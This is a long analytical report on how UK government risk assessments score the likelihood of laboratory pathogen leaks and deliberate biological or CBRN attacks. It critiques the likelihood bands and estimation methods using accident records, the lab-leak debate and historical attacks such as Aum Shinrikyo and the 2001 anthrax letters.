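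Averaging likelihood scores loses a lot of information even when the groups are clear. Suppose a group contains a chemical attack that scores 4 and a biological and a nuclear attack that each score 1. The average is 2, which stands for a chance of 0.2–1%. But the chemical attack alone has a chance of at least 5%, so the chance of some attack from the group is also at least 5%. The average makes the biological attack look more likely than officials think it is, because its own score stands for a chance below 0.2%. Three attacks that each score 2 would give the same average.

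The biological score is secret, so outside experts cannot compare it with the laboratory score or see whether AI has raised it, and AI has no separate entry on the matrix. If AI made a biological attack more likely while better border checks made a radiological one less likely, the average might not change.

Past attacks in the UK give officials little evidence for the scenario. The government cites two that challenged national security, neither of them biological. Alexander Litvinenko was killed with radioactive polonium in 2006, and the nerve agent Novichok was used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018, which later led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. Officials also judge that terrorists in the UK are more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised explosives.

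The preparations described on the page suit an attack at a known place and time. Emergency services arrive quickly, specialists manage the scene, and victims may need decontamination. Officials assume that, for some contamination events, existing capabilities save some of the casualties and limit the spread of hazardous material. But a secret release of a contagious pathogen might leave no scene to manage, and the first sign could be patients arriving at several hospitals days later. The Cabinet Office allows for this only briefly, noting that some circumstances might require a wider public health response.

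An attack with a contagious pathogen could also cause a pandemic. Officials rule out a pandemic in the laboratory entry but not in the attack entry, where they mention a widespread event with catastrophic effects. They do not say whether that event includes an epidemic that keeps spreading after the release. They do not specify an engineered pathogen in either the attack or the laboratory scenario. The pandemic scenario could include one because it covers pathogens that nobody has identified yet.

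### The scores from 2023 to 2026

The table gives the impact score first and the likelihood score second. It includes outbreaks of emerging infectious disease, such as Ebola, for comparison with laboratory release.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 |
| Larger-scale CBRN attacks | 5 / 2 or 3 | 5 / 2 or 3 | 5 / 1 or 2 |
| Medium-scale CBRN attacks | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
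| Smaller-scale CBRN attacks | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Outbreak of an emerging infectious disease | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Laboratory release | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |

Some of these scores are inferences. The 2026 figures come from the matrix in the government's guide, which shows each risk by number but does not name them all. The order of the 2025 list suggests that laboratory release is number 36 and that larger, smaller and medium-scale CBRN attacks are numbers 7, 8 and 9. For larger-scale attacks, the likelihood is a range inferred from their position relative to other catastrophic risks. In 2023 and 2025, these attacks were placed above a civil nuclear accident and below a pandemic.

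The pandemic and laboratory scores have not changed. The Independent's *Putin’s ‘energy ransom’ and deadly virus escaping lab* reported a pandemic likelihood starting at 5% in the 2023 register, which fits the 5–25% band the government gives in 2026. Because the bands are wide, the chance of a laboratory release could have risen from 0.02% to 0.18% without changing its score.

Officials rate a laboratory release as much less serious than an outbreak of an emerging disease. The outbreak scores two points higher for impact and is rated more than 25 times as likely. The difference in likelihood is plausible, since infections can arrive from anywhere while the laboratory entry covers only accidents in the UK. The difference in impact is less convincing because it depends on officials' assumption that a leak would be met with a quick response and working drugs. In 2025 laboratory release shared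 its cell in the risk matrix with a major maritime pollution incident, a ship blocking a major port, and exposure to radiation from transported, stolen or lost goods.

The attack scores did change in 2026. Medium-scale attacks rose one point for impact and fell one for likelihood. Larger-scale attacks had been level with a failure of the national electricity network but moved to a lower likelihood band than that failure.

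The government says that new evidence has strengthened a number of its assessments of terrorist and state threats, so officials may have rescored particular attacks. They may also have rearranged the groups. Moving one scenario from the larger-scale group to the medium-scale group could produce both changes without any rescoring, if that scenario was the most likely attack in its old group but less likely and more harmful than those in its new one. Readers who see only the averages cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether the biological scenarios played any part.

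### The Health Security Risk Assessment

UKHSA published the first edition of its health assessment in June 2026 to give more detail on health risks than the national register does. The assessment covers 22 risks over the next five years. The two highest are an influenza pandemic and a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus.

These two scenarios show how much the assumed response matters. In the influenza scenario, the virus spreads before preventive measures can stop it, and half the population develops symptoms. In the coronavirus scenario, a vaccine takes about three months to develop and begin rolling out, and cases fall significantly after six months. There are 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. Together, the scenarios give health planners some of the variety the Inquiry asked for, although both diseases spread through the airways.

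UKHSA acknowledges that this may skew its ranking. It did not write a pandemic scenario for every type of disease, so respiratory infections may rank highest partly because analysts considered their worst forms. Future editions may include pandemics that spread through sexual contact or blood.

None of the 22 scenarios begins with a deliberate release or a laboratory accident. Analysts mostly sorted infectious diseases by how they spread, and the infections arise from causes such as travel, contaminated food, falling vaccination rates and newly established mosquitoes. Ebola, Lassa fever and Nipah virus, which high-containment laboratories also handle, appear only as infections linked to travel. UKHSA included pandemic influenza, extreme heat and extreme cold from the national register because they can seriously affect health, but it did not include biological attack or laboratory release,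 which can also do so.

UKHSA also left out "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international outbreak. Its analysts thought their method was unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat, and they expected such a disease to resemble one of the scenarios they had already written. The Cabinet Office uses a similar method but does score an unknown pathogen.

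Scoring a disease that nobody has seen gives planners a reason to prepare for it, but the evidence behind the score comes largely from past natural pandemics. UKHSA's caution avoids false precision, but the same reasoning would exclude an engineered pathogen that does not exist yet. UKHSA describes its list as a selection and plans to add more risks in later editions.

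## How likely a laboratory leak is

The UK gives laboratory release the lowest of its five likelihood scores, a chance below 0.2% over five years. For accidents, the responsible department bases its estimate on "extensive data, modelling, and expert analysis", according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

A 0.2% chance over five years is about 0.04% a year, or one event every 2,500 years. Officials therefore think the local outbreak in their laboratory scenario would happen less often than that under present conditions.

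British history alone cannot establish a rate as low as 0.04% a year. When a type of accident has not happened for n years, the 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is about 3/n. After 50 years without an accident, the limit is still about 6% a year, and it would take about 7,500 such years to reach 0.04%. The score must therefore depend mostly on modelling and expert judgement, but the public entry for laboratory release includes neither a model nor a count of past accidents.

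*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists a British case, a smallpox infection at the University of Birmingham's medical school in 1978. It killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above the smallpox laboratory and apparently never went into it. How the virus reached her is still uncertain.

One such accident in about 50 years is a rate of 2% a year, or roughly a 10% chance in five years, which would score 4 rather than 1. A lower score is reasonable because British laboratories now follow stricter rules and no longer hold smallpox, and the official scenario concerns an influenza-type pathogen. But the lowest band implies a yearly risk at least 50 times lower than this crude estimate, and officials should publish their reasons for believing the risk is that low.

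### The usual calculation

Analysts who estimate the chance of a pandemic from a laboratory usually multiply three terms:

expected number of widespread outbreaks = N × p × q

The chance of at least one widespread outbreak is 1 − (1 − pq)^N, where N is the number of laboratory-years, p is the chance that a pathogen escapes in one laboratory-year, and q is the chance that an escape spreads widely. When this chance is small, it is approximately N × p × q.

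A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year, so ten laboratories over five years make 50. Only laboratories whose pathogens could spread between people should count towards N. An anthrax laboratory could have a deadly accident, but it adds almost nothing to pandemic risk because people rarely catch anthrax from each other. Some analysts count worker-years instead, because counting laboratories gives a team of five the same weight as a team of 50.

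Even N is hard to find. In a 2026 report, GAO recommended that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps agencies and researchers took to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk pathogen projects its agencies support. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

An escape, whose probability is p, can happen when contaminated air, water or waste leaves the building, or when an infected worker goes home. The worker poses the greatest risk when nobody knows about the infection, so the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) treats every undetected or unreported infection as a release into the community.

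The data for p come mainly from accident reports, whose quality varies. According to the same supplement, reporting to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was sporadic in past years. Reporting is probably much more complete under the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, because its rules are strict and the FBI enforces them. Even laboratories that follow the rules, however, cannot report infections they have not noticed.

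The last term, q, depends on how contagious the pathogen is and how soon somebody responds. A simple model shows why many escapes would end by themselves. If each patient infects R others on average, but the number varies a good deal from patient to patient (following a geometric distribution), an outbreak that starts with one person dies out with probability 1/R if R is above 1. With R at 1.5, two-thirds of outbreaks end without any intervention, and q is about 33%. If three infected people leave the laboratory before anyone notices, q rises to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. For a pathogen with R below 1, q is close to zero.

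Multiplying average values of p and q can also understate the risk, because a badly run laboratory may be both more likely to have an escape and slower to notice it. In a made-up example, half of all laboratories have a p of 0.1% and a q of 10%, and the other half have a p of 0.3% and a q of 50%. The averages are 0.2% and 30%, which multiply to 0.06%. The true average risk is 0.08% per laboratory-year, a third higher, and nearly all of it comes from the worse half.

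### What accident records can and cannot supply

Manheim and Lewis found 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016, both accidental and deliberate. They included only pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and gathered cases from academic papers, news stories, books and government documents without a systematic search. The incidents include deaths, infections that only a blood test revealed, and exposures after which nobody fell ill.

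The list is a lower bound because workers fear blame for accidents, laboratories fear losing their funding, and a state with an illegal weapons programme has strong reason to hide any accident in it. A 2019 review of medical papers had found only three of the 71 incidents, so academic literature alone would have given a far smaller total.

The dates and places in the list also depend on where people looked. An organisation called the Sunshine Project asked American universities for accident records covering 2003 to 2006, and many entries come from those years. Accidents may also have become more common as research on possible bioterrorism agents expanded after 2001, but the list is not enough to tell. Most of the known incidents happened in the United States, though this does not show that American laboratories are the most dangerous. The country does a lot of this research, and its freedom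 of information laws let outsiders request the records.

Above all, nobody knows how many laboratory-years produced the 71 incidents, so dividing one by the other to get p is impossible.

A much larger collection of incidents has the same gap. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* describes a study of 1,126 laboratory incidents between 1900 and 2025, led by researchers at Mahidol University in Bangkok. The researchers identified 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks, defining an outbreak as five or more cases.

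About 13% of the incidents were therefore outbreaks. That figure is probably far too high an estimate of q for small outbreaks, because an outbreak is much more likely to enter the records than a minor accident. It is also of little use for estimating q for large outbreaks, since five cases are far fewer than a pandemic would cause.

The study is more useful for comparing kinds of accident. The odds of an outbreak were about 100 times as high when staff handled a pathogen that they had failed to kill completely, probably because people who believe a sample is harmless take fewer precautions and may pass the sample on to others. Leaks of wastewater or infectious aerosols raised the odds about sixfold, and work with animals raised them nearly fourfold.

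More dangerous pathogens were strongly linked to deaths but only weakly to outbreaks. Clinical and academic laboratories were also more likely than research laboratories to have an outbreak. A national assessment that counted only the highest-containment laboratories could therefore miss much of the danger.

### SARS, the 1977 influenza and COVID-19

The most relevant evidence for q comes from pathogens known to spread between people. The SARS coronavirus, which killed nearly 800 people in the 2002–2003 epidemic, escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In Singapore, a student caught it at a biosafety level 3 facility. The researcher infected in Taiwan worked at a level 4 facility, the highest level of containment.

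Two researchers in Beijing fell ill. The virus then spread to six or eleven people outside the laboratory, depending on the source Manheim and Lewis consulted, and killed one researcher's mother.

None of the three escapes caused an epidemic, which is encouraging but weak evidence that escapes seldom spread widely. Even if the chance of an escape spreading widely (q) were 63%, there would be a 5% chance that none of the three did. SARS was also easier to contain than many viruses because patients were most infectious after they had become visibly ill. People with influenza can pass it on before they have symptoms.

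The influenza strain that appeared in 1977 spread around the world and infected millions of people. It closely resembled strains from the 1950s, although a virus that had kept circulating since then should have changed much more. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced the 1977 strain, but they list a laboratory accident, a live vaccine that caused infections, and deliberate release as possible explanations.

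The explanation affects the calculation because a laboratory accident would count as a leak, but a vaccine trial that gave people a live virus would not, since the virus left the laboratory on purpose. Better airlocks and training might have prevented an accident, but they would not have prevented a pandemic caused by a trial.

Official bodies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied data the group requested. Among American intelligence agencies, the FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA have favoured a research-related origin, while the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies favoured natural exposure in an assessment published in 2023. The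 agencies made most of these judgements with low confidence. The White House has presented a laboratory leak as the true origin since April 2025.

If the 1977 influenza and COVID-19 both came from laboratories, there have been two laboratory pandemics in about 50 years, which implies a chance of roughly 18% in any five years. If only one did, the chance is about 10%. If neither did, the record gives only an upper limit of about 26%. These figures apply to the whole world, not to British laboratories, and they include mild pandemics such as the 1977 influenza, which was much less deadly than the pandemic in the UK register.

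An assessor who thinks there is a 30% chance that COVID-19 came from a laboratory can count it as 0.3 of a leak instead of choosing one explanation. Two assessors who disagree about its origin can then see how much of the difference between their scores comes from that disagreement.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby against Fouchier

Most estimates of laboratory risk concern accidents with natural pathogens, but the sharpest dispute began with an engineered virus. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier and his team in Rotterdam announced that they had altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human influenza. Supporters hoped the work would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines, while critics feared an accident could start a pandemic.

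Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued for stopping such experiments until officials had assessed the risks. They calculated an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year from American reports of four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3. They used models of contagious influenza outbreaks to estimate the chance that one infection would start a pandemic, which ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year that an accident starts a pandemic.

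Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an average from many laboratories should not be applied to his own. The American infections mostly involved bacteria, and none had spread to other people. His laboratory was purpose-built with extra containment. Its trained staff were vaccinated, and antiviral drugs and isolation were available after a known exposure. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each of these protections and arrived at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

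The two estimates differ largely over whether safeguards fail independently. Five safeguards that each fail once in 100 times would all fail together only once in 10 billion times, if one failure never makes another more likely. But a worker who does not notice an exposure will not report it, take antiviral drugs or go into isolation. If a mistake of this kind defeats all five safeguards once in 100,000 times, the risk of all five failing is about 100,000 times higher than if they failed independently.

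The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) objects that Fouchier mostly discusses mechanical systems, although human error causes a high percentage of laboratory incidents. Good design cannot prevent every mistake, and it is unclear how far training would reduce undetected infections.

In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne pathogens. A professor there had invented the chamber, which was supposedly foolproof. According to Manheim and Lewis, the same chamber was involved in exposures at two other universities that year.

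Fouchier is right that a careful laboratory can be much safer than average. Vaccinating staff, for example, should make workers less likely to fall ill and less likely to infect somebody else. But an estimate of one event in 33 billion years requires near-certainty that no single cause could make the safeguards fail together, and no laboratory has enough experience to justify that confidence.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. It is based on only four infections, so by the usual statistical test the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year, before allowing for undetected infections. Bacterial infections are also probably a poor guide to the chance of catching a modified influenza virus, because bacteria enter the body in different ways.

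Better data on human error would help in estimating how likely a leak is. For a 2016 study commissioned by NIH, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific looked for such data in the transport, chemical and nuclear industries, which have long studied how often people make mistakes. But how often operators push the wrong button in a control room may not be a good guide to how often researchers tear a glove.

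Lipsitch and Inglesby's approach is the better starting point for a national risk assessment. A government has to assess all the laboratories in the country, including the careless ones, and a few of those could account for most of the risk. Fouchier's approach would be useful for judging one laboratory's safety plan, as long as the calculation allowed for several safeguards failing together.

### From laboratory-years to a likelihood score

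A hypothetical country with ten laboratories doing research like Fouchier's would accumulate 50 laboratory-years over five years. At the low end of the published range, 0.01% per laboratory-year, the chance that at least one accident starts a pandemic in that time is about 0.5%, which scores 2 on the UK scale. At the high end, 0.1%, the chance is about 4.9%, which scores 3.

| Assumption about p × q per laboratory-year | Chance over 50 laboratory-years | UK score |
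|---|---|---|
| 0.003% (lowest p and q) | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 3 |
| 0.3% (highest p and q) | 14% | 4 |

The first and last rows also allow for the uncertainty of having only four recorded infections. They combine the extreme values of both terms, so the true value probably lies between them. Even so, two competent analysts could easily put the same laboratories in different bands.

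The number of laboratories matters just as much. With 100 laboratories instead of ten, the range of 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year would give a five-year chance of about 5–39%. A country could therefore improve safety at every laboratory, and its overall risk could still grow if it built new ones quickly enough.

These figures do not directly contradict the UK's score for laboratory release, because they describe a pandemic and the UK scenario is a local outbreak, but they can be used to check it. If Britain had ten laboratories working with influenza-type pathogens, a five-year chance below 0.2% would mean a chance below 0.004% per laboratory-year. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate of 0.2%, the score would be right only if fewer than one infection in 50 led to a local outbreak with deaths. That is possible if staff report accidents promptly and drugs work, as the official scenario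 assumes, but much harder to believe for infections that nobody notices.

The UK government could make its score easier to check by publishing its values for N, p and q, or at least a range for each. An attacker could not use these values to work out which building to target. Critics could then argue about a particular assumption instead of a single band that covers everything below 0.2%.

### Rules, practice and the research they cover

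Without good accident data, officials may fall back on judging laboratories by their rules. GAO compared published biosafety and biosecurity guidance in ten members of the G20 group of large economies, including the UK, China and the European Union, with ten key components of American guidance. Nine of the ten members had guidance comparable to at least one component for all biological research. Only Australia, Canada and China had guidance comparable to most of the additional precautions that the United States applies to high-risk pathogens and research.

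GAO did not examine whether laboratories follow the rules or whether governments enforce them, so its comparison cannot provide a value for p. The main American biosafety manual is advisory, although many laboratories base their own policies on it. The select agent regulations, however, carry legal penalties.

Rules also determine which research receives extra scrutiny, a category governments have found difficult to define. The United States issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026, after more than a decade of changing definitions. Its earlier policy on "dual use research of concern" covered work that could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge or products someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Another policy applied to research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens made more contagious or more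 harmful.

Both definitions depended on what people expected before the work began. This makes sense when deciding whether to approve a project, but an experiment can produce a more dangerous pathogen than anyone expected. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump addressed this by defining "dangerous gain-of-function research" to include work that achieves certain dangerous results as well as work that seeks them. He also told officials to revise or replace the existing policy.

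The definition affects the risk estimate. A narrow definition gives a small number of laboratories (N) and a high chance of serious harm from each escape (q), while a broad one adds many laboratories whose pathogens are unlikely to spread. An analyst who takes N from a broad definition and q from a narrow one will overstate the danger. Funding rules can lead to an underestimate. The policy on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens applied only to federally funded research, so a count based on it would leave out a privately funded laboratory doing the same experiments.

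## How the likelihood of a deliberate attack is judged

UK officials assess deliberate attacks, which they call malicious risks, by judging whether anyone wants to carry out the attack (intent), whether those people would be able to (capability), and how exposed their targets are (vulnerability). They combine the three judgements into one percentage chance of an attack in the two-year period. They use a different method for these risks because an attack depends on someone's decision, and that person can react to what the government does. For a laboratory accident, analysts can estimate the chance from how often people and equipment fail.

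### Intent, capability and vulnerability

Officials have also used these judgements to decide which attacks to assess. Under older guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a risk could enter the NSRA if it had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that potential attackers had the intent and capability, and that the UK was vulnerable. A biological attack could therefore enter the NSRA before anyone had estimated its probability, but its owner then had to give a percentage, as the owners of other risks did.

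The government has not published the rule for combining the three judgements. In the 2025 register, the UK government says only that officials balance intent against capability and vulnerability, using data and expert insight. One natural method is to multiply:

chance of an attack = chance that someone attempts it × chance that the attempt produces a working weapon × chance that defences fail to stop it

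Multiplying made-up values of 20%, 5% and 50% gives 0.5%, which scores 2. Multiplication gives a sensible answer at the extremes, because an attack that nobody can carry out has no chance of happening, however much somebody wants it. If officials instead rated each factor from 1 to 5 and took the average, a group with strong intent and no capability would look moderately dangerous. Some security checklists leave out the attacker because their users have no access to intelligence, so they overstate the risk of attacks that no likely attacker could carry out.

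The three factors also affect each other. People with scientific training may be more likely to attempt a biological attack because they think they could succeed, so the average extremist's capability is a poor guide to that of the people who try. Unlike a flood, an attacker can also respond to defences by choosing another target, so protecting one building may reduce the national risk by much less than it reduces the risk to that building.

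A single percentage doesn't show who the attackers might be. A 2% chance of an attack over two years could mean 200 people who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, or one state with a 2% chance of ordering an attack. Tighter controls on dangerous materials could stop many of the 200 people but would barely hinder a state with its own laboratories.

### From probability words to scores

Intelligence analysts across the UK government describe likelihood using a shared set of phrases, the Probability Yardstick. According to the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts prefer phrases to exact figures because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure would look too precise. Officials who score attacks for the national register use the same phrases but attach slightly different probability ranges to them.

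| Phrase | Range for intelligence analysts | Range in the register | Register score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 0–5% | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 5–25% | 4 |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | 25–35% | 5 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 40–50% | 5 |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | 55–75% | 5 |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | 80–90% | 5 |
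| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | 95–100% | 5 |

The two scales don't match well. Five of the seven phrases describe chances above 25%, which all get the same score. Below 5%, where the worst attacks probably fall, one phrase covers three scores. An attack at the old entry threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year has about a 0.002% chance of happening over two years. An analyst could use "remote chance" for that attack and for one 2,000 times as likely.

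To choose between 1, 2 and 3, an owner who hears that an attack has a remote chance therefore still needs to know whether that chance is below 0.2%, between 0.2% and 1%, or above 1%. Analysts adopted the phrases to avoid this kind of precision. They may well give the owner a number in private, but the government has not explained how they would arrive at one.

Analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its probability. An analyst could be highly confident that an attack has a 1% chance, or give the same 1% with low confidence and expect to revise it after the next intelligence report. For biological attack, both the likelihood score and the confidence rating are secret.

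In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned engineers to review the method behind its 2019 assessment. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on that review, says confidence in the likelihood of malicious risks is limited because the threat changes quickly. The reviewers also heard that secrecy can cut threat analysts off from the emergency workers who would respond to an attack. Those workers may know a good deal about vulnerability, so losing their knowledge affects the score as well as the response.

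### Two years against five

In the 2019 assessment, UK officials estimated the chance of each scenario occurring within the next year. In the government's 2023 register, they used two years for attacks and five years for accidents and natural hazards, which they felt able to assess confidently over a longer period. They still plot both kinds of risk on one matrix and describe the scores as comparable.

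If the danger is the same at every moment (a constant hazard), a chance p over two years can be converted into a chance over five:

chance over five years = 1 − (1 − p)^(5/2)

A 4% chance of an attack over two years is equivalent to a chance of 1 − 0.96^2.5, or about 9.7%, over five years, which is why an attack can score 3 when an equally frequent accident scores 4. The same conversion gives five-year equivalents for all the bands.

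| Score | Attack, over two years | Same attack, over five years | Accident, over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.5% | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% | above 51% | above 25% |

A small chance over two years becomes about 2.5 times as large over five. Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one below it, so using the longer period is equivalent to moving up a little over half a band. Any attack with a chance between about 2% and 5% over two years would move from band 3 to band 4 if officials assessed it over five.

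According to The Record, a cyber security news site, the 2023 register gave larger-scale CBRN attacks a 1–5% chance, equivalent to 2.5–12% over five years, and laboratory release a chance of less than 0.2%. The gap between the two likelihoods was therefore wider than their positions on the matrix suggested.

Converting a two-year probability into a five-year one by assuming constant risk fails when the danger changes over time. Suppose the chance of an attack is 4% over the first two years, and the yearly risk then doubles because a new group acquires the necessary skills. The five-year chance is about 15%, compared with 9.7% if the risk had stayed constant. The conversion also fails if the 4% is the chance that a single plot exists, and officials think the plotters would certainly strike within two years. The five-year chance is then still 4% unless new plotters appear.

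Such changes are a good reason for officials to avoid forecasting attacks five years ahead, but a two-year score is still not comparable with a five-year one. Officials could keep both periods and print a yearly rate beside each score. The Royal Academy of Engineering also warns that the shorter period may not leave enough time to build strategic defences. A new vaccine or laboratory network can easily take longer than two years.

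### What past attackers wanted and could do

Few people have carried out biological attacks, but officials can learn something about each of the three factors from the known cases. These cases also show why officials need to estimate the likelihood of an attack separately for lone attackers, organised groups and states.

A lone attacker is hard to detect because there may be no accomplices to reveal the plan and few messages to intercept. However, people acting alone usually lack the capability to carry out a biological attack. The main exception is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence could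 not by itself prove where the anthrax came from.

If the FBI was right, the attacker's capability came from a job in a government programme. In that case, officials estimating the danger from lone attackers should pay particular attention to the few people who already work with dangerous pathogens. Vetting those people would reduce the risk more than watching a much larger number of untrained extremists.

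Organised groups can pool money and skills, but their aims vary. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh deliberately gave 751 people salmonella poisoning in The Dalles, Oregon. Nobody died, and the group had little reason to want deaths, because it hoped to win a county election by keeping other voters at home. Health officials first blamed restaurant workers' poor hygiene, and investigators established the real cause only about a year later.

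Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, wanted to kill large numbers of people. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists. It attempted biological attacks over several years, but investigators have not linked any deaths to them. The group then used the nerve agent sarin to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

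Aum's failure is good evidence that intent, money and scientific staff do not guarantee a working biological weapon. It is weaker evidence about vulnerability, because the Japanese police did not stop the biological attacks and learned of them only after the attack on the underground. Aum also turned to a different weapon when its biological weapons failed. Determined groups may therefore kill people in some other way even where a biological attack is scored as unlikely.

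States have far more capability. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme, which continued long after it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. No Soviet attack with biological weapons has been confirmed.

For a state, the estimate depends mostly on intent, which may depend on whether there is a war. If the chance of war with a state is 2% over two years, and the chance that it would use biological weapons in that war is 5%, the combined chance is 0.1%. Both figures are made up, but they show how a diplomatic crisis could quickly raise the score even if the state's laboratories stayed the same.

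That calculation leaves out secret attacks in peacetime. Britain holds the Russian state responsible for the poisonings of Litvinenko and the Skripals, so officials cannot assume that a state would wait for a war. Christopher East, a former British biosecurity official, warns in IBTimes UK's *Russia Could Hit the 'Soft Underbelly of the UK' With Covert Bioweapons* (2026) that hostile states could use biological threats against Britain's food supply or armed forces. Because an outbreak can look natural, a state might expect to get away with denying an attack, and so have less reason to fear retaliation.

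### Estimating a rate from no events

No confirmed biological attack since 1945 has killed more than 1,000 people, the threshold for the top level of the UK's fatality scale, but the rate of such attacks may still be above zero. The rule of three, which gives the 3/n limit for laboratory accidents, also applies here. If attacks this deadly happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

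For the 81 years since 1945, the upper limit is 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. Over two years that is 7.1%, which would score 4, but much lower rates also fit the record.

| Worldwide rate of such attacks | Chance of none in 81 years | Chance of at least one in two years | UK score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 years | 96% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 in 300 years | 76% | 0.7% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 years | 44% | 2.0% | 3 |
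| 1 in 30 years | 7% | 6.4% | 4 |

The record therefore casts doubt on the score with the highest rate in the table, but it is compatible with the other four and gives little basis for choosing among them.

The rule of three also needs several assumptions:

- The rate stayed the same throughout. If technology has changed so much that only the past 25 years are relevant, the limit rises to 12% a year, or about 21% over two years.
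- Attacks are independent of each other. One success might inspire imitators or bring in much stricter controls.
- The record is complete. An attack that everyone took for a natural outbreak would be missing from it.
- The analyst chose the type of event and the starting date without looking at the results. Starting in 1945 leaves out Japan's biological attacks on China during the Second World War, which killed thousands of people.

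The estimated likelihood depends heavily on how the event is defined. The Oregon attack killed nobody, but its 751 casualties would score 4 on the UK's scale for casualties alone. An analyst who counted attacks of that size would have at least one past event on which to base an estimate.

These figures are also worldwide, while the UK register needs one for Britain. If Britain were the target of one in 20 such attacks, the upper limit would fall from 7.1% to about 0.4% over two years, which scores 2. But the one in 20 is a guess, and a contagious pathogen released in another country could still reach Britain.

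Dividing the number of events by the number of years currently gives a rate of zero, which would score 1. A single new attack would raise the rate to 1 in 81 years, or about 2.4% over two years, and the score to 3, even if the underlying danger had not changed.

An alternative is Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior estimate and adjusts it as evidence arrives. *Danger Zone*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, discusses its use for terrorism risk. Suppose three analysts each think the true rate is either one attack in 100 years or one in 2,000. Before looking at the record, they give the higher rate a chance of 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. After allowing for 81 years without an attack, they put the chance of one in the next two years at about 0.19%, 0.7% and 1.6%. These fall in likelihood bands 1, 2 and 3, so analysts who agree on the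 evidence and the mathematics can still score the risk differently.

The calculation is still worth using because it shows exactly where the analysts disagree. Officials could publish the range of their experts' starting estimates without revealing anything about targets.

Insurance prices, which can sometimes serve as an outside check on estimates of rare losses, are little help in judging the likelihood of a deliberate attack. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, finds that insurers can cover only a limited amount of the losses from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, because those losses are uncertain and could be very large.

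### Whether history overstates or understates the danger

The best reason to think that the famous cases exaggerate the danger is that most of them did little harm. Aum had advantages that few groups have had since, and still failed. The 2001 attacker probably had access that almost nobody else has, and the United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens afterwards. Most terrorists also have easier options. The UK government considers an attack with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials significantly less likely than a conventional one. A group that wants public support may also avoid using a contagious disease because it could kill the group's own supporters.

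The historical record leaves out whatever attackers and governments have managed to hide. Investigators might never have solved the Oregon case if the movement's leaders had not fallen out, and Soviet officials concealed an enormous programme for years. Police probably stopped some plots, which are evidence of intent even though nobody fell ill. Attacks may also be rare partly because of spending on prevention, so a government that cut that spending in response to their rarity could make them more common.

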